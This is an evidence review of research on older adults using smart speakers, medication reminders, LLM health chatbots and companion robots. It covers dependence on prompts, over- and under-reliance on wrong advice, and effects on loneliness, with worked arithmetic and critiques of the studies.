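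Of the 30 participants, 29 completed the final questionnaires. Yiannis and colleagues report an average "adherence" of 70%, ranging from 29% to 100%. A goal counted for the week if the person gave at least one reply about it other than "no" or "stop", so the figure is a poor guide to whether people took their medicines as prescribed. Someone with three goals and 52 prompts could score 100% with three such replies, one for each goal. On average, people spoke to the programme 12 times a week. Keeping up with activities and appointments was the most popular goal, chosen by 12 of the 15, and the only one to fall short of the researchers' target for replies.

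Participants gave the programme 56 out of 100 for usability, which the researchers call marginally acceptable, with individual scores from 28 to 79. Eleven of the 15 said they would like to use it frequently, but eight felt they had to learn a lot before they could use it. MATCHA's users, who were keener on their speakers to begin with, had given MATCHA 85 on a similar questionnaire.

By the end, people had met or exceeded 25 of the 37 goals the researchers could assess (68%), and 9 of the 15 participants had reached the overall score for success. The average goal score rose from 36.8 to 57.6, where 50 means things went as expected. This is weak evidence that the speaker helped. At the start, the psychologist could give each goal only one of the two lowest ratings, so scores had far more room to rise than to fall. Participants also rated their own success, together with their care partners.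 The comparison group set no goals, and participants might have improved without any device, just from spending an hour deciding what they wanted to do while a psychologist and a spouse listened.

The two groups did differ on one questionnaire, which has 19 questions about how often people use memory strategies and is scored from 0 to 76. The average score rose from 37.4 to 39.9 in the programme group and fell from 35.1 to 33.5 in the comparison group. After adjusting for starting scores, the difference was 5.0 points (95% interval 0.03 to 10.1; P=.049).

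The researchers compared the groups on 16 scores and subscores, and the rise in memory strategies was the only significant difference. The groups did not differ significantly in depression, satisfaction with memory, memory ability, attitudes to illness, everyday functioning or caregiver burden. If the programme had no effect and the 16 results were independent, the chance of at least one P value below .05 would be about 56%. The results aren't independent, but the rise could easily be due to chance. A trial this small could also have missed real benefits on the other measures.

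If the rise is real, it could be a gain or a sign of dependence. Yiannis and colleagues suggest that it may reflect the Echo's own alarms, lists and calendars, so people may have scored higher partly because the trial gave them another strategy. That would still be a gain if they also kept using the paper calendar and checking the pillbox, but closer to dependence if Alexa had replaced those habits. The higher total slightly favours a gain, because swapping one strategy for another should leave the score about the same. But people could have lost a habit even though the total rose, and their ratings of their own memory ability barely changed.

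Turning the prompts off in week 13 would have shown what people still did without them, but the trial ended at week 12, and participants could keep the Echo. No one counted pills, although six people had chosen the goal that covered medicines. None of the home studies of speaking assistants discussed here, whether scripted or built on a language model, withdrew the reminders and then measured the doses people took.

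### When memory is declining anyway

There is a good argument that dependence does little harm to someone with dementia. Suppose a man took his daily pill 80% of the time two years ago, but would take it only 50% of the time today if he had never had reminders. With a speaker reminding him, he takes it 85% of the time. If he has become so dependent on the speaker that he takes 40% of his pills when it fails, he misses 4.2 pills in a week's outage. Without dependence he would have missed 3.5. Most of the fall from 80% to 40% comes from his illness. Dependence adds less than one missed pill during the outage, and the speaker improves his adherence in every other week. Withholding reminders to keep his memory in practice would do him more harm than good, and might be unkind.

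Devices fail and services close, sometimes without warning. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, disrupted Alexa and many other services, and some users' alarms didn't go off. In June 2023, Google shut down Conversational Actions, the system that let outside developers build voice programs for its speakers, and those programs stopped working. Nobody appears to have counted the doses that older users missed because of either event.

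Field studies often record smaller failures. Technical problems forced the researchers to withdraw VOICE-COG's cooking assistant after two weeks. Remindful had clock errors. Some older adults gave up their speakers when a study stopped providing their internet connection. When a study or public programme ends, people can also lose an assistant they have come to need. LLM assistants are no safer, since most depend on a remote server for each reply.

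The reply is strongest when it accounts for the rest of the household. Without a speaker, the man who would take 50% of his pills unaided might have had a call from his daughter every morning. If she stopped calling when the speaker arrived, an outage leaves him with neither reminder, and p2 falls even though his memory is no worse than it would have been. The wife in one of the Remindful homes said that the prompts were really for her. If she had come to rely on them to know when to check on her husband, a failed tablet would have left both of them without a reminder. None of the laboratory experiments could detect this kind of dependence, because they tested people one at a time.

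Reminders still make sense for people with failing memories, but so does a backup. This could be a visible pillbox, which works in a power cut, or a daughter who rings when the speaker goes offline, provided that her alert doesn't depend on the same broken connection. Telling people that a device can fail does no harm. In Dupre and Ball's experiment, students who knew there was only a 50% chance of a reminder did just as well as the others when it appeared, and thought about the task about twice as often beforehand. Leaving out half the reminders would be a bad idea, though, because the students did far worse without them.

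## Trusting an assistant that is wrong

An assistant can cause harm while it is still running. For example, a smart speaker may announce the wrong dose in its usual voice, giving the listener no reason to doubt it. People can also ignore an assistant that is right.

### Four outcomes and two error rates

Trust is an attitude, such as believing that the speaker is usually right, while reliance is an action, such as taking the pill it announces. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, separate the two because researchers can observe and measure reliance. It is appropriate when someone follows right advice and rejects wrong advice:

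| | The person follows the advice | The person doesn't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Each error has its own rate:

over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance rate = right advice not followed ÷ all right advice

A reminder assistant can also be wrong by staying silent. A man who skips a dose because the speaker failed to announce it has relied on the speaker when it was wrong.

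Suppose a woman asks an assistant 100 questions about her medicines in a year, and it answers 95 correctly. She follows 94 of the right answers and four of the five wrong ones. Counting the wrong answer she rejected, she acts correctly 95 times out of 100, but her over-reliance rate, the share of wrong answers she follows, is 4 ÷ 5 = 80%. She could still be harmed if one of those four answers told her that she could take aspirin with her blood thinner.

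Her neighbour uses the same assistant but has become wary after noticing a few of its mistakes. He rejects all five wrong answers, but also 38 of the 95 right ones. His over-reliance rate is zero, but his under-reliance rate is 38 ÷ 95 = 40%, and he responds correctly to only 62 of the 100 answers. If one of the right answers he rejected was to keep taking a heart drug, he could end up worse off than she does.

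Some researchers define over-reliance more narrowly, counting it only when the person would have chosen better alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines it more broadly as reliance without adequate checking, so someone who accepts a correct answer on faith is also over-relying. The paper points out that a language model's answer can be partly right, which doesn't fit neatly into a two-by-two table. An answer might give the correct dose but leave out an important warning.

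*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) measured how community health workers responded to correct and incorrect advice. With one chatbot, Health-Dept-Bot, they trusted 90.5% of the correct advice and followed 9.1% of the incorrect advice. The researchers' score for "calibrated trust" is the first figure minus the second, which here is 81.4. Someone who believes either all of the advice or none of it scores zero. Health workers are better placed than most patients to recognise bad advice, so these figures can't be used as estimates for older adults at home.

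### Older adults and a faulty medication aid

In a laboratory, researchers can control when an assistant is wrong and observe how people respond. In *Age differences in trust and reliance of a medication management system* (2005), a doctoral thesis also published as a journal article with Wheatley and Scialfa, Ho asked older and younger adults to follow a simulated medication routine. Computer instructions specified which medicines to take, when and how much. Sometimes the instructions left out a dose or gave the wrong amount.

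The older participants trusted the computer more and, as a result, were more likely to miss doses it hadn't announced and to take the wrong amount when its instructions were wrong. *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users* (Ho, Kiff and colleagues) reports that over-reliance was more common when the computer was highly reliable, but still frequent when it was right only 67.5% of the time. The paper doesn't give the size of the age difference, so the experiment is good evidence that older adults can over-rely on a medication aid, but a poor guide to how often they would.

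The older participants tended to check the computer more often than the younger ones, so inattention doesn't explain the result. Ho and colleagues think working memory is part of the reason. To notice that an instruction is wrong, people have to remember the right one. Workload may matter too, since the age difference has mostly appeared when participants had several things to do at once. In one flight simulation with only two tasks, older and younger adults noticed the machine's errors equally well.

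People who know their own pills well may be better than Ho's volunteers at spotting a wrong instruction, but a new prescription or mild cognitive impairment would make that harder.

Ho and colleagues argue that designers should make aids for older adults as accurate as possible, even though a highly reliable aid makes people complacent. Simple arithmetic supports them. If 10% of instructions are wrong and a man follows half of the wrong ones, he makes five mistakes per 100 instructions. If only 1% are wrong and he follows nine-tenths of the wrong ones, he makes about one. He is much safer with the more accurate aid, although his over-reliance rate (the share of wrong instructions he follows) has nearly doubled.

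Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, gave 30 questions about managing diabetes to 45 older adults and 45 students, none of whom had diabetes. A third worked without help, and the rest saw suggestions from a simulated phone app that showed a picture of either gears or a smiling doctor. The app was wrong on ten questions. The researchers warned participants that the app wasn't always reliable and told them the correct answer after each question.

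Older participants answered 54% of the questions correctly without the app, 63% with the gears version and 66% with the doctor version. The app helped, but participants did no better than if they had agreed with every suggestion, which would have scored 67%. Pak and colleagues don't report how often people accepted the ten wrong suggestions, so their results don't give an over-reliance rate.

The experiment does show how far stated trust can differ from behaviour. Older adults followed the app's suggestions more readily when it had the doctor's picture than when it had the gears, although they rated their trust in it about the same (5.1 and 5.2 out of 7). On a scale from 1 (rejecting the suggestion at once) to 4 (accepting it at once), their average rose from 3.1 to 3.3, and the students' rose by a similar amount. Across all participants who used the app, the correlation between stated trust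 and behaviour was 0.35, so stated trust explained only about 12% of the variation in behaviour.

In other experiments, older adults relied on machines too little. In *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, 45 younger and 45 older adults screened X-ray images of luggage, some of them with an aid that caught 90% of targets but raised false alarms on 25% of images without targets. Only the younger group screened more accurately with the aid, although both groups thought it equally reliable. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* reports that older adults tend to over-trust automation in experiments but express more negative opinions of self-driving cars than younger people do in surveys. Age alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether someone will trust an assistant too much.

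### False alarms and ignored reminders

Evidence from homes is scarcer, but one early field study, by Ho and colleagues, found signs of both errors. Honeywell tested a monitoring system called the Independent LifeStyle Assistant (I.L.S.A.) in the homes of 11 older people from March to July 2003. If someone hadn't opened their medication container within a set period around the dose time, the system telephoned them with a recorded reminder.

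One woman decided to take her medicine half an hour early, which was one minute outside the period the system allowed, and it reminded her anyway. The system was working as designed, but she thought the reminder was wrong. Another user complained that the system hadn't noticed a change in routine. At least one person told the researchers that she didn't trust it. Ho and colleagues expect some users to reject such a system after one or two failures.

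This distrust may be reasonable even when the equipment is quite accurate. Suppose a woman takes her pill on 90 days out of 100, and the sensor fails to register nine of those doses. It detects all ten missed doses, so it is right on 91 days. But nine of her 19 reminders (47%) are false. If she obeys every reminder without checking, she takes nine double doses, and if she ignores them all, she misses ten doses that the reminders could have prompted her to take. She could avoid both mistakes by checking the pillbox each time, if she keeps doing so after several false alarms.

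*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of 30 years of research, describes how frequent, unspecific alerts also lead to fatigue and low trust among health professionals. The Remindful user who insisted that he had already done a task may have been reacting the same way.

The Honeywell study also came close to documenting over-reliance. Several people disliked the telephone reminders so much that they opened the container on time without taking the pill, to stop the system from calling. The researchers say they had legitimate reasons for skipping the dose. But one of them also used the system's adherence report to remember whether she had taken her pill. On a day when she had only opened the container, the report would wrongly show that she had taken it. Ho and colleagues warn that she could miss a pill this way, though they don't report that she did.

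The study also included a small test of whether people had come to depend on the prompts. The researchers turned the reminders off and monitored adherence for two weeks. Those who had responded well to the system seemed to keep managing on their own, though 11 homes are too few to establish this.

No home study of older adults appears to have measured over-reliance directly. To measure it, researchers would need to know which of the assistant's outputs were wrong and what the person did after each one. Home studies have mostly recorded replies, medication container openings or opinions of the device, so researchers can't tell from them what share of wrong advice people followed.

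### Medical answers from early voice assistants

Before language models, the main worry was that people would act on whatever Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant told them. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, 2021) cites an earlier study of questions about medicines and emergencies. Nobody took the medicines, but clinicians judged that 29% of the queries could have led to harm, and 16% to death, if people had acted on the advice.

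In the follow-up experiment, 32 people with an average age of 42 each read out four questions about medicines. A hidden research assistant played back answers that commercial assistants had given, all four of them potentially harmful. In one question, a person with asthma who was taking a blood thinner wanted something for a headache. The answer listed aspirin and several similar painkillers, which can cause dangerous bleeding in someone on that drug.

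Participants said they would follow the advice in 54 of 128 cases (42%), look for more information in 43, and contact a health professional in 23. Because every answer was bad, the 42% is an over-reliance rate, but it measures only what participants said they would do. Someone with a real headache and aspirin at home might act differently.

Before answering, the simulated assistant repeated the question back, either correctly or in a garbled form. People intended to follow the advice in 33 of 64 cases (52%) after a correct repetition and 21 of 64 (33%) after a garbled one. One participant explained that trust came from being understood: "I said 'this.' You listened." The evidence for a difference between correct and garbled repetition is borderline, because the reported P value of .04 appears to come from a one-sided test. If the difference is real, it is worrying for LLM assistants, because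 they can restate almost any question accurately, so people will rarely hear the garbled replies that made some of Bickmore's participants suspicious.

### Older adults and LLM health chatbots

Estimates of how many older adults ask chatbots for medical advice vary widely. *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* (Reading Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 574 Americans aged 50 and over and found that 63% had used ChatGPT for medical information at least once. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), only 9 of 74 older participants (12%) had ever used a language model for anything, compared with 47 of 56 younger ones (84%).

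Much of the gap probably comes from differences in who took part. The American survey used a paid online panel with an average age of 58, and 93% of its members went online more than once a day. Only 42 of them were 70 or older, and 23 of those had asked ChatGPT about their health. The other study found no significant age difference in stated trust in AI, but most of its older participants had no experience with language models to base their answers on.

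How often chatbots make errors about medicines depends on the model and the question. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared answers from ChatGPT 3.5 and physicians to 70 drug questions that health professionals had sent to a German hospital in 2023, and found factual errors more often in ChatGPT's answers. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found that Copilot and Gemini gave highly accurate answers about cancer pills, but the answers were only moderately complete and hard to read. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, which covered weight-loss surgery in general, not only medicines, 5.4% of the chatbots' answers were incorrect, compared with 17.3% of the experts'. Among the chatbots, Llama had an error rate of 12.5%, while ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 gave no incorrect answers.

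Newer models have replaced many of those tested, so the percentages don't describe what an older adult would hear from an assistant in late 2026. They may also make assistants look more accurate than they would be at home, because the researchers in the cancer study asked clear, simply worded questions, whereas someone at home may forget to mention taking a blood thinner. In a review cited by Reading Turchioe and colleagues, 88% of studies reported incorrect or incomplete output from language models. This doesn't mean that 88% of answers were wrong, because the figure is a share of studies.

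None of these studies shows how often older adults check what a chatbot tells them about a medicine. Studies of other groups suggest that many people wouldn't. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which people with access to AI checked facts less and did worse on medical questions. Liu and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's answers and watched 77 people, with an average age of 22, use it for a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. Those who relied on it heavily sometimes hesitated and asked it follow-up questions, but still accepted the error. Asking the assistant whether it is sure doesn't give the person an independent source, though it may feel like checking.

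Evidence on who accepts bad advice comes mainly from surveys. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people ten accurate and five inaccurate chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and rashes. Participants rated the inaccurate answers as accurate 23% of the time, ranging from 11% for one about heartburn to 36% for one about headaches with disturbed vision. They also rated the accurate answers as inaccurate 14% of the time.

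Neither age nor health literacy (confidence in understanding health information) predicted trust. A tentative tone made little difference because people thought the chatbot sounded confident anyway. However, only 19 participants were 55 or older, and the survey excluded anyone over 65. Tone, accuracy and disclaimers varied together across the answers, so the survey can't separate their effects. The researchers decided which answers were accurate, and no clinician checked their decisions.

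Vordenberg, Nichols and colleagues, in *Investigating Older Adults' Perceptions of AI Tools for Medication Decisions*, asked a much more relevant group, 1,245 Americans aged 65 and over. Participants imagined taking aspirin, the heartburn drug ranitidine or the cholesterol drug simvastatin, and rated how likely they would be to stop if various sources recommended it:

| Source of the recommendation | "Extremely likely" to stop, across the three drugs |
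|---|---|
| Their own doctor | 60–69% |
| A pharmacist without access to their records | 18–29% |
| AI that reads their records, with their doctor's approval | 15–23% |
| AI that reads their records and advises them directly | 9–17% |
| AI that asks them questions and advises them directly | 10–16% |

People with higher health literacy were less willing to follow the AI and more willing to follow the doctor. Similarly, Reading Turchioe and colleagues found that 79% of people with inadequate health literacy had asked ChatGPT about their health, compared with 60% of the others. The people least able to judge an answer may therefore be the most likely to ask for one and act on it. But neither survey tested whether these people follow more wrong advice, and in Denecke and Gabarron's survey, health literacy made no difference to trust.

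Vordenberg and colleagues' low figures for AI are not necessarily reassuring. All three recommendations had some medical basis, and ranitidine had left the American market because it contained a probable cause of cancer. The survey didn't distinguish people who would keep taking it despite a correct warning, and so under-rely on the AI, from people who would sensibly call their doctor first. It also ran from December 2023 to January 2024, when most older adults had little experience of such tools.

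### Admitting doubt, explaining and referring

Designers can try to reduce both errors by having the assistant admit when it doesn't know, explain its advice or refer people to a professional. They can't count on users learning from experience when to trust it. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance to the quality of a language model's advice when the researchers told them the right answers. The researchers found no significant adjustment without that feedback.

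When an assistant reminds someone to take a pill they have already taken, they often notice the mistake at once because they remember taking it. A wrong answer about mixing two medicines may never be discovered, or may lead to a dizzy spell weeks later that nobody connects with it. People may therefore learn to distrust reminders sooner than medical answers, even though a wrong answer can be more dangerous.

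General warnings have had mixed results. In Bickmore's experiment, people said they would contact a health professional in 19 of 64 cases when the assistant warned that its information was no alternative to a doctor's advice, and in 4 of 64 without the warning. Some participants said they would stop taking the warning seriously if they heard it every time. Denecke and Gabarron found that disclaimers did not consistently affect people's willingness to seek a second opinion. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about risk changed how much people trusted language models for health information but not how confident they felt about deciding when to rely on them. A warning that lowers trust in everything an assistant says could lead people to rely on it too little instead of too much.

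Explanations can help or mislead, depending on what they contain. *The Decision to Verify* cites work in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations did worse when its answer was wrong, presumably because the explanation made the error more convincing. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports the most promising result. People who distrusted a language model saw an argument for its answer, while people who trusted it highly saw an argument for a different answer. Under-reliance among distrustful users fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and over-reliance among trusting users fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. An assistant at home would need to gauge how much its user trusts it, and hearing arguments for two different doses could confuse someone with memory problems.

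None of these experiments tested reminders that explained why they came, although MATCHA's users had asked for such explanations. Ho and colleagues suggest that the woman who took her medicine early might have kept her trust in I.L.S.A. if it had shown her what it had recorded and when. An explanation such as "The container hasn't been opened since eight o'clock" also gives people something they can check, unlike a bare instruction to take the pill.

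In the study of cancer drugs, Gemini sometimes refused to answer, and the researchers point out that this may lead people to trust the answers it does give more. Refusals protect users only if the assistant refuses when it is likely to be wrong, but Liu and colleagues note that the uncertainty language models express often doesn't match their accuracy well.

Referring people to a pharmacist is the simplest safeguard against a wrong answer about medicines, but no study here tracked whether older adults then called one. Participants in Vordenberg and colleagues' survey gave a pharmacist's recommendation far less weight than their doctor's, perhaps because the pharmacist in the survey couldn't see their records. An assistant could help by reading out the person's full list of medicines during the call, as long as the list is up to date.

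## Companionship, loneliness and attachment

Older adults also talk to assistants for company, and then feeling less alone matters more than getting correct answers. Loneliness is the distress people feel when their relationships fall short of what they want. Social isolation means having few contacts, whether or not the person minds. A widow whose daughter visits every day may be lonely because she misses her husband, while a man who speaks to someone only once a week may be content. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* (Bergsträsser, Schmahl and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 20% to 34% of older adults in China, Europe and the United States are lonely.

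Attachment is an emotional bond with the device, as when someone strokes a doll or misses a robot that is away for repair. A device replaces human contact when someone spends less time with people because of it. Either can happen without the other. A woman may love her robot and still see her friends every week, or she may dislike the robot and her son may still visit less because she has it.

### How the UCLA Loneliness Scale works

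Of the 79 studies that Bergsträsser and colleagues reviewed, 55 measured loneliness with a questionnaire from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The full version has 20 questions about how often the person feels a certain way. Each answer, from "never" to "always", scores one to four points, so totals range from 20 to 80, and higher totals mean more loneliness. A three-point drop could mean that three answers each moved one step, say from "sometimes" to "rarely". The registry entry for one trial, the University of Nebraska's *The Loneliness Epidemic Tailoring Interventions to Reduce Loneliness and Pain* (2022), counts 28 to 43 as moderate loneliness and anything above that as high, but notes that there is no standard cut-off.

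In the three-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, people report how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. The maximum score is nine in studies with three possible answers per item and 12 in studies with four.

The scale measures feelings, so it suits loneliness but not isolation. It is also slightly ambiguous when the companion is a machine. Someone who thinks of a talking doll as company may report that she no longer lacks companionship, though she is as isolated as before. If she feels better, that is still a real benefit.

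### Eight trials and a very wide interval

Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) give the most recent pooled estimate in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*. They found eight randomised trials with 611 participants, published up to November 2025. Few of these trials tested anything like an assistant used at home. Several tested companion robots or computerised cognitive training, often in groups or institutions, and the review doesn't list a language model as a component in any of the eight trials.

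Across seven trials, people who had the technology scored slightly lower for depressive symptoms than those who didn't (Hedges' g = −0.25, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.02). Hedges' g is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores, which made it possible to combine trials that used different questionnaires.

The reduction in depressive symptoms may have had little to do with companionship. In trials of cognitive exercises, g was −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.19), compared with −0.07 (−0.47 to 0.33) in trials of companionship. These intervals overlap, so the comparison doesn't prove that exercises work better than companionship, but the evidence that the technology reduces depressive symptoms comes mainly from the trials of cognitive exercises.

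For loneliness, the estimate was much larger but inconclusive (g=−0.67, −2.57 to 1.23). The standard deviation on the UCLA scale was about 10 points in an earlier trial, so the estimate equals a fall of about 7 points, with an interval from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 12. The result is compatible with a very large benefit, no effect or serious harm.

The interval is wide partly because only three trials, with 190 people in the analysis, measured loneliness. With so few trials, the method Gou and colleagues chose multiplies the standard error by about 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96. This is sensible because three trials give a poor estimate of how much results vary. The usual multiplier would have given an interval of roughly −1.5 to 0.2, which still includes zero.

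The other reason is that the trials' results differed. Gou and colleagues estimate that 89% of the variation between them was beyond what chance would explain. One trial held weekly group sessions with PARO, a robot seal that doesn't talk, for people with mild dementia. Another put a robot in British care homes for two weeks. Only the third tested a voice assistant with people living alone. A family couldn't learn much about any one of these programmes from an average of all three, even a precise one.

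The result also depends on which trials reviewers count as AI. Two older trials in care settings, one with PARO and one with Sony's robot dog AIBO, found that loneliness fell, but neither is among the eight. The finding of "no clear effect" therefore leaves open whether companions reduce loneliness.

Reviewers also disagree about how far to trust the trials they include. Gou and colleagues judged most of theirs to have a low risk of bias. Bergsträsser and colleagues used the same rating tool and rated all 24 randomised trials in their own review as high risk, mainly because participants rated their own loneliness and knew which group they were in. The stricter judgement seems right for loneliness, but even an excellent trial would get the same rating, because participants will always know whether they have a talking robot.

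### Home trials and makers' figures

Individual trials provide better evidence on people living at home. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) lent a small talking robot called BOCCO emo to people in and around Tokyo. Shade and colleagues published a trial of voice-assistant routines the same year. The best-known figures for ElliQ, a tabletop robot that New York gives away, come from user surveys reported in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include employees of the robot's maker. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) summarises an analysis of data from users of the South Korean doll Hyodol.

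| Device | People | Comparison group | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOCCO emo, Murayama and Takase | 68 living alone, 4 weeks | No robot | Fell 3.1 points more with the robot (0.4 to 5.9) |
| Voice assistant, Shade and colleagues | 50 living alone with pain, 12 weeks | The same assistant with a standard routine | Fell with the personalised routine |
| ElliQ, Broadbent and colleagues | 173 users, at least 30 days | None | 80% agreed that they felt less lonely with it |
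| ElliQ, New York State | 107 users, at least 30 days | None | "95% reduction" |
| Hyodol, in Zhang and Qin | Users in three groups by pattern of use | Other users | No significant change |

The Tokyo trial has the clearest design. Its participants were 82 years old on average, nearly all were women, and all had reported some loneliness beforehand. The researchers had chosen loneliness as the main outcome in advance. Well-being also improved slightly more with the robot, by 1.9 points out of 25, but depression did not differ significantly between the groups.

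The benefit was less than half the 7-point difference that Murayama and Takase had considered meaningful and planned the trial around. The robot group started about 2 points lonelier than the other group and ended 1.5 points less lonely, but part of its larger fall may have occurred because high scores tend to move back towards the average.

When a participant spoke to the robot, BOCCO emo, a trained operator read the message and wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to speak. Operators were available day and night, and participants exchanged an average of 5.5 messages a day with them. Relatives could also send messages through the robot. The trial is therefore good evidence that regular, kind messages from strangers and family can ease loneliness a little, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a machine that writes its own replies.

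Murayama and Takase argue that the results probably apply to automated robots, because people who use them describe similar experiences. But their participants said the exchanges felt authentic because they knew a person had written the words. A third group that received the same messages by telephone would have shown whether the robot added anything.

In the trial by Shade and colleagues, every participant had an automated voice assistant. According to the registry entry, one group had a standard routine of 15 minutes of meditation, trivia and a joke every morning and evening. The other group's routine was tailored to each person's personality and tastes. The trial can therefore test whether tailoring helps, but not whether having a voice assistant is better than having none.

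Zhang and Qin report a significant fall in loneliness only for the personalised routine, while USC's account of the same study, *AI Useful in Helping Older Adults who Experience Pain and Depression* (2025), reports one in both groups. A significant fall in only one group wouldn't show that its routine was better, because the other group may have narrowly missed significance. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 59 participants, but they had 50. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Older Adults' Engagement and Usability With AI-Driven Interventions*, adds that the loneliest people may not have joined.

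A trial described in *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* compared voice assistants with and without video. Loneliness fell more with video, but this trial also had no group without an assistant.

The 80% figure for ElliQ can't be compared with a change on the UCLA scale. Users were asked whether they agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot there, so they had to imagine how they would have felt without it. The robot itself asked the question, and some users may have been reluctant to answer no. Of the 278 users approached, 105 didn't answer, and those who did had used the robot on more days. The share of all 278 who felt less lonely would be 50% if none of the 105 did, and 87% if all of them did.

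*The Impact Of The State-Funded Program* (2024), from ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, reports "a 95% reduction in loneliness" in New York, and Broadbent and colleagues repeat the phrase. It almost certainly means that 95% of the 107 users said they felt less lonely. It can't describe a change in UCLA loneliness scores, because even a fall from the highest possible score to the lowest would be only 75%. The response is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and Broadbent and colleagues call for randomised trials.

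Findings on Hyodol are mixed. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* cites studies that link the doll to fewer depressive symptoms and better quality of life. In the analysis that Zhang and Qin summarise, loneliness and depression fell in some groups of users, but the declines could have been due to chance. Zhang and Qin also describe a study of a care robot that did have a comparison group. Over two months, loneliness, isolation and depression improved more among 30 people living alone with the robot than among 30 without it.

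### Telephone calls and open conversation

Loneliness research on assistants that run on language models has only just begun. One of the largest services is South Korea's CLOVA CareCall, which telephones people instead of putting a device in their homes. *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression* reports that the technology company Naver launched it in March 2020 to ask about Covid symptoms. In November 2021 it began using Naver's language model to hold conversations with older people living alone, and since August 2022 it has been able to recall earlier calls. By March 2025 about 30,000 people were receiving its calls.

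Staff at a public institution register each person with CareCall, an AI service that phones them periodically, asks about their health and daily life, and sends the staff a report. Because a call may lead to an in-person visit, a study would have to separate the effect of the visit from that of the conversation. The CareCall paper reports benefits for memory and depression in people with dementia. Those results don't show whether the calls reduce loneliness among people who live alone, the group the service was meant to reach.

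Other early results are mixed. Zhang and Qin describe a three-month, non-randomised study of 120 people living alone, in which loneliness scores improved with an AI voice chatbot. In an eight-week experiment with 110 people living alone, a chatbot for dementia prevention had no significant effect on isolation. When another team gave a companion robot a newer language model, it replied faster and its conversation seemed more natural, but users' ratings of its companionship hardly changed. Fluent conversation may be necessary but not sufficient for good companionship.

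### Loneliness among chatbot users in Guangzhou

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 and over in Guangzhou, China. In the previous three months, 168 of them (39%) had used an AI chatbot for company, to share their day or to seek comfort. Most used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot. The researchers recruited through six community health centres, so the 39% isn't an estimate for the whole city.

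Users were less lonely than non-users, averaging 5.0 against 5.9 on the three-question UCLA loneliness scale (scored here from 3 to 9), even though they had smaller networks of family and friends. After adjusting for those networks, age, education, health, recent bereavement and other differences, the researchers estimated the gap at about 1.2 points (0.9 to 1.5). It was wider among people with few contacts (1.6 points) than among those with many (0.7).

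A survey like this can show that chatbot use and lower loneliness occur together at one point in time, and in which groups, but not which came first. Talking to a chatbot may have made people less lonely, or less lonely people may be more inclined to try one. Users were better educated and more confident with phone apps. The researchers adjusted for both, but they had no record of how lonely anyone had been before starting to use a chatbot.

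People who stop using a chatbot could also distort the comparison. Suppose ten lonely people try one, and the five who find it unsatisfying quit within a month. Those five appear in the survey six months later as non-users. The remaining users look less lonely than everyone else, even if the chatbot hasn't changed how anybody feels.

The survey also asked users about emotional dependence, such as whether they found it hard to stop talking to the AI or felt unsettled when it was unavailable. This differs from dependence on prompts, which concerns what people remember to do. Users averaged 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, and each additional point was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness (0.49 to 1.01). By these figures, a user about 1.5 points above average would be roughly as lonely as a non-user, but the comparison is approximate because the two estimates come from separate models.

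How often people used the chatbot had no clear relation to loneliness. A woman who talks to Doubao every evening because she can't calm down without it is more likely to be lonely than one who talks to it every evening for fun. But the survey can't show whether her reliance made her lonely or her loneliness made her rely on it. Chen and colleagues wrote the dependence questions themselves and say the scale still needs proper testing. Their results support asking users how they feel when the chatbot is unavailable, but are not a good reason to tell someone to stop using it.

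### Attachment and pretence

Companion makers often design their products to encourage attachment. *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* describes Hyodol as a 20-inch doll that is designed to simulate a grandchild and asks its owner to hold its hand after taking medicine. In *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, users said that reminders about pills and meals made them feel cared for. One man at first thought the doll was just smart, but later told it stories about his childhood as if it were his grandchild.

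Attachment can be a comfort. Fortune (2023) describes a New York widow, married for 65 years, who wondered whether she could have got through the months after her husband's death without ElliQ. "I have somebody to talk to," she said. Attachment could also cause distress if the device broke or a public programme ended. Murayama and Takase collected their last questionnaires when staff came to take the robots away, so they did not measure whether participants then felt lonelier than before they had the robots.

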